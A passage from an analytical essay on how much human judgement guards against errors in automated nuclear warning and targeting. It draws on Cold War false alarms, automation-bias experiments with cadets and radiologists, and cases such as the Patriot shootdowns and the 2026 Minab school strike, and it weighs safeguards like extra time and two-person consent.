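Procedures also continued after officers had stopped believing the warning. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later the false warnings returned and the bomber crews started their engines again, although engineers had installed a program to recognise such warnings.

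Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come “uncomfortably close to premature reactions”. Both judgements can be right, because bombers with their engines running are still many steps from an attack but could alarm a rival that sees them.

The senators also wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one. The record is therefore limited evidence about human judgement, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well as one who could tell real alarms from false ones.

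### Five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a civilian airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were tense. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he judged this one false. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket plumes.

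Petrov judged the warning false mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. RFE/RL adds that he did not fully trust the recently installed system and that ground radars still had not confirmed the launches minutes later.

Petrov was partly lucky in the kind of error he faced. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, the warning would have looked like the barrage he expected in a real attack. He would also have had less reason to doubt a system with a long record of success. The radars could have exposed a false report of any size, but only after several minutes.

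Petrov may also not have been the only barrier. According to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post and so a weak source, the system had automatically alerted the general staff because it had counted five missiles. If so, his judgement mattered because it could change what the general staff believed about an alert they had already received.

### What the false alarms can prove

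Officers caught the false alarms of November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, and September 1983, but four successes in four attempts are very little evidence of reliability. If officers had a 48% chance of catching each false alarm, they would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.48^4). The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

Circumstances also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been more nervous, and might have launched bombers or done something worse, if the American false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been more tense.

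These cases show that people can reject a false warning under pressure when they have evidence that does not come through the faulty equipment. The Americans had satellite and radar readings, and Petrov had ground radar. A model that merged all the readings could remove that independent check. Its errors might also be harder to recognise, because a wrong but plausible assessment gives officers fewer clues than a warning of 220 missiles followed by no explosions.

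### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can study how people respond to wrong advice without waiting for a crisis. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. After most of their answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

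Participants who were moderately familiar with AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after AI advice 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. In the practice rounds, participants chose correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

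A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), provides better evidence about errors. It repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The rows on wrong and right advice cover only the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves.

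| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

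The adjusted figures are the most relevant to a human check because they estimate how often a person accepts a wrong recommendation. They account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. After adjustment, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve, less than half the public's rate. The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did.

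Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The cadets were also not officers on watch, and no lives depended on their answers.

A warning centre might see more automation bias than the experiment did. The advisers in the experiment were often wrong, whereas a good warning model would be right almost every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and not errors of omission, such as overlooking a real missile because the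 system raised no alarm.

Professional experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice, but doesn't eliminate the tendency. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists were told that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram they read. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

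### The Patriot shootdowns and the Minab strike

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures, including errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and a practice of defaulting to automated settings. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. The Patriot crew was in the loop, but it had about a minute to decide whether to fire, little evidence beyond the machine's label, and training that had not concentrated on identifying false alarms.

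Less is known about the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, there was a human check and it did not prevent the strike.

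Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg about flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no findings. Outlook India reported in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

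The military began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

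Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed. Old information can mislead people without any AI, as in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on faulty maps.

AI can reduce the human attention each target gets. Kahn and colleagues describe an Army corps that used Maven and twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. For the same number of targets, that leaves about one-hundredth of the staff time for each.

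### When the person is the one who is wrong

Human judgement can also make things worse. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

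The experiments had similar results, with both cadets and civilians rejecting correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some may simply have been confident in their first answer. But if a model correctly identified a false alarm and a frightened officer overruled it, the human in the loop would have increased the danger.

The damage from a person's mistake depends on what that person has the power to do. If a launch needs human approval, someone who doubts a real warning can delay retaliation, but forces that survive the attack can still respond. Believing a false warning is worse because it can start a war. Human control is therefore safer when it lets people stop a launch than when it lets them overrule evidence against one.

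In the United States, the president has sole authority to order nuclear use, so a human-only rule offers no protection if the president panics or misjudges the situation.

### More time

The false alarms are the best evidence for giving people longer to decide. NORAD needed eight minutes to assess its 1979 alarm, and Petrov had to wait for radar data. In a 2022 experiment with a low-stakes prediction task, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time were less likely to stay close to an AI's suggestion. Horowitz and Kahn's study is weaker evidence about time, because whenever they changed the time limit, they also changed how much of the aircraft was hidden.

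As with the minutes that faster warning might save, extra time helps most if new evidence arrives during it.

### Training with planted errors

Laboratory evidence for exposing people to an automated system's failures during training is fairly direct, but the studies are small. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more carefully, although some still checked too little.

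In a 2000 study using a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the automation, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. In missile warning, such training might therefore help more with false alarms than with missed attacks.

Planted errors are themselves risky, as the events of 1979 show. A command should use them only on equipment with no connection to the live warning network, such as that at the separate test site NORAD built after the false alarms.

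### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Participants in both aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Even with this precaution, the cadets accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations. The researchers had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much the precaution helped.

In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often than those who did not, whether it was right or wrong. The method seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That could still be useful in missile warning, where believing a false attack report is more dangerous than doubting a real one.

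A command can apply the same idea to its organisation. After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures. This is encouraging, but NORAD had also changed its message format and error checks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison alone.

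Hart and Goldwater also wanted the officers who decide whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it. Nobody they questioned disagreed, but they admitted the idea had received little or no formal study.

### A second person's consent

Two people should catch more wrong recommendations than one, but only if they don't make the same errors. Suppose each accepts 8.3% of wrong recommendations, as the cadets did. If their errors are independent, both will accept a wrong recommendation about 0.7% of the time. If the second person repeats half of the first person's errors, both will accept one about 4% of the time.

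In the 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events the system had not reported. The crew members worked together with the same equipment. A second officer who used separate data and answered before hearing the first officer's answer might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

Requiring a second official to approve a president's launch order could also stop a mistaken order even if every computer had worked correctly. Missile crews can't do this, because they don't know why the president gave the order. The second official would need access to the evidence and the legal power to refuse, so the United States would have to end the president's sole authority to order a launch, which a human-only rule leaves in place.
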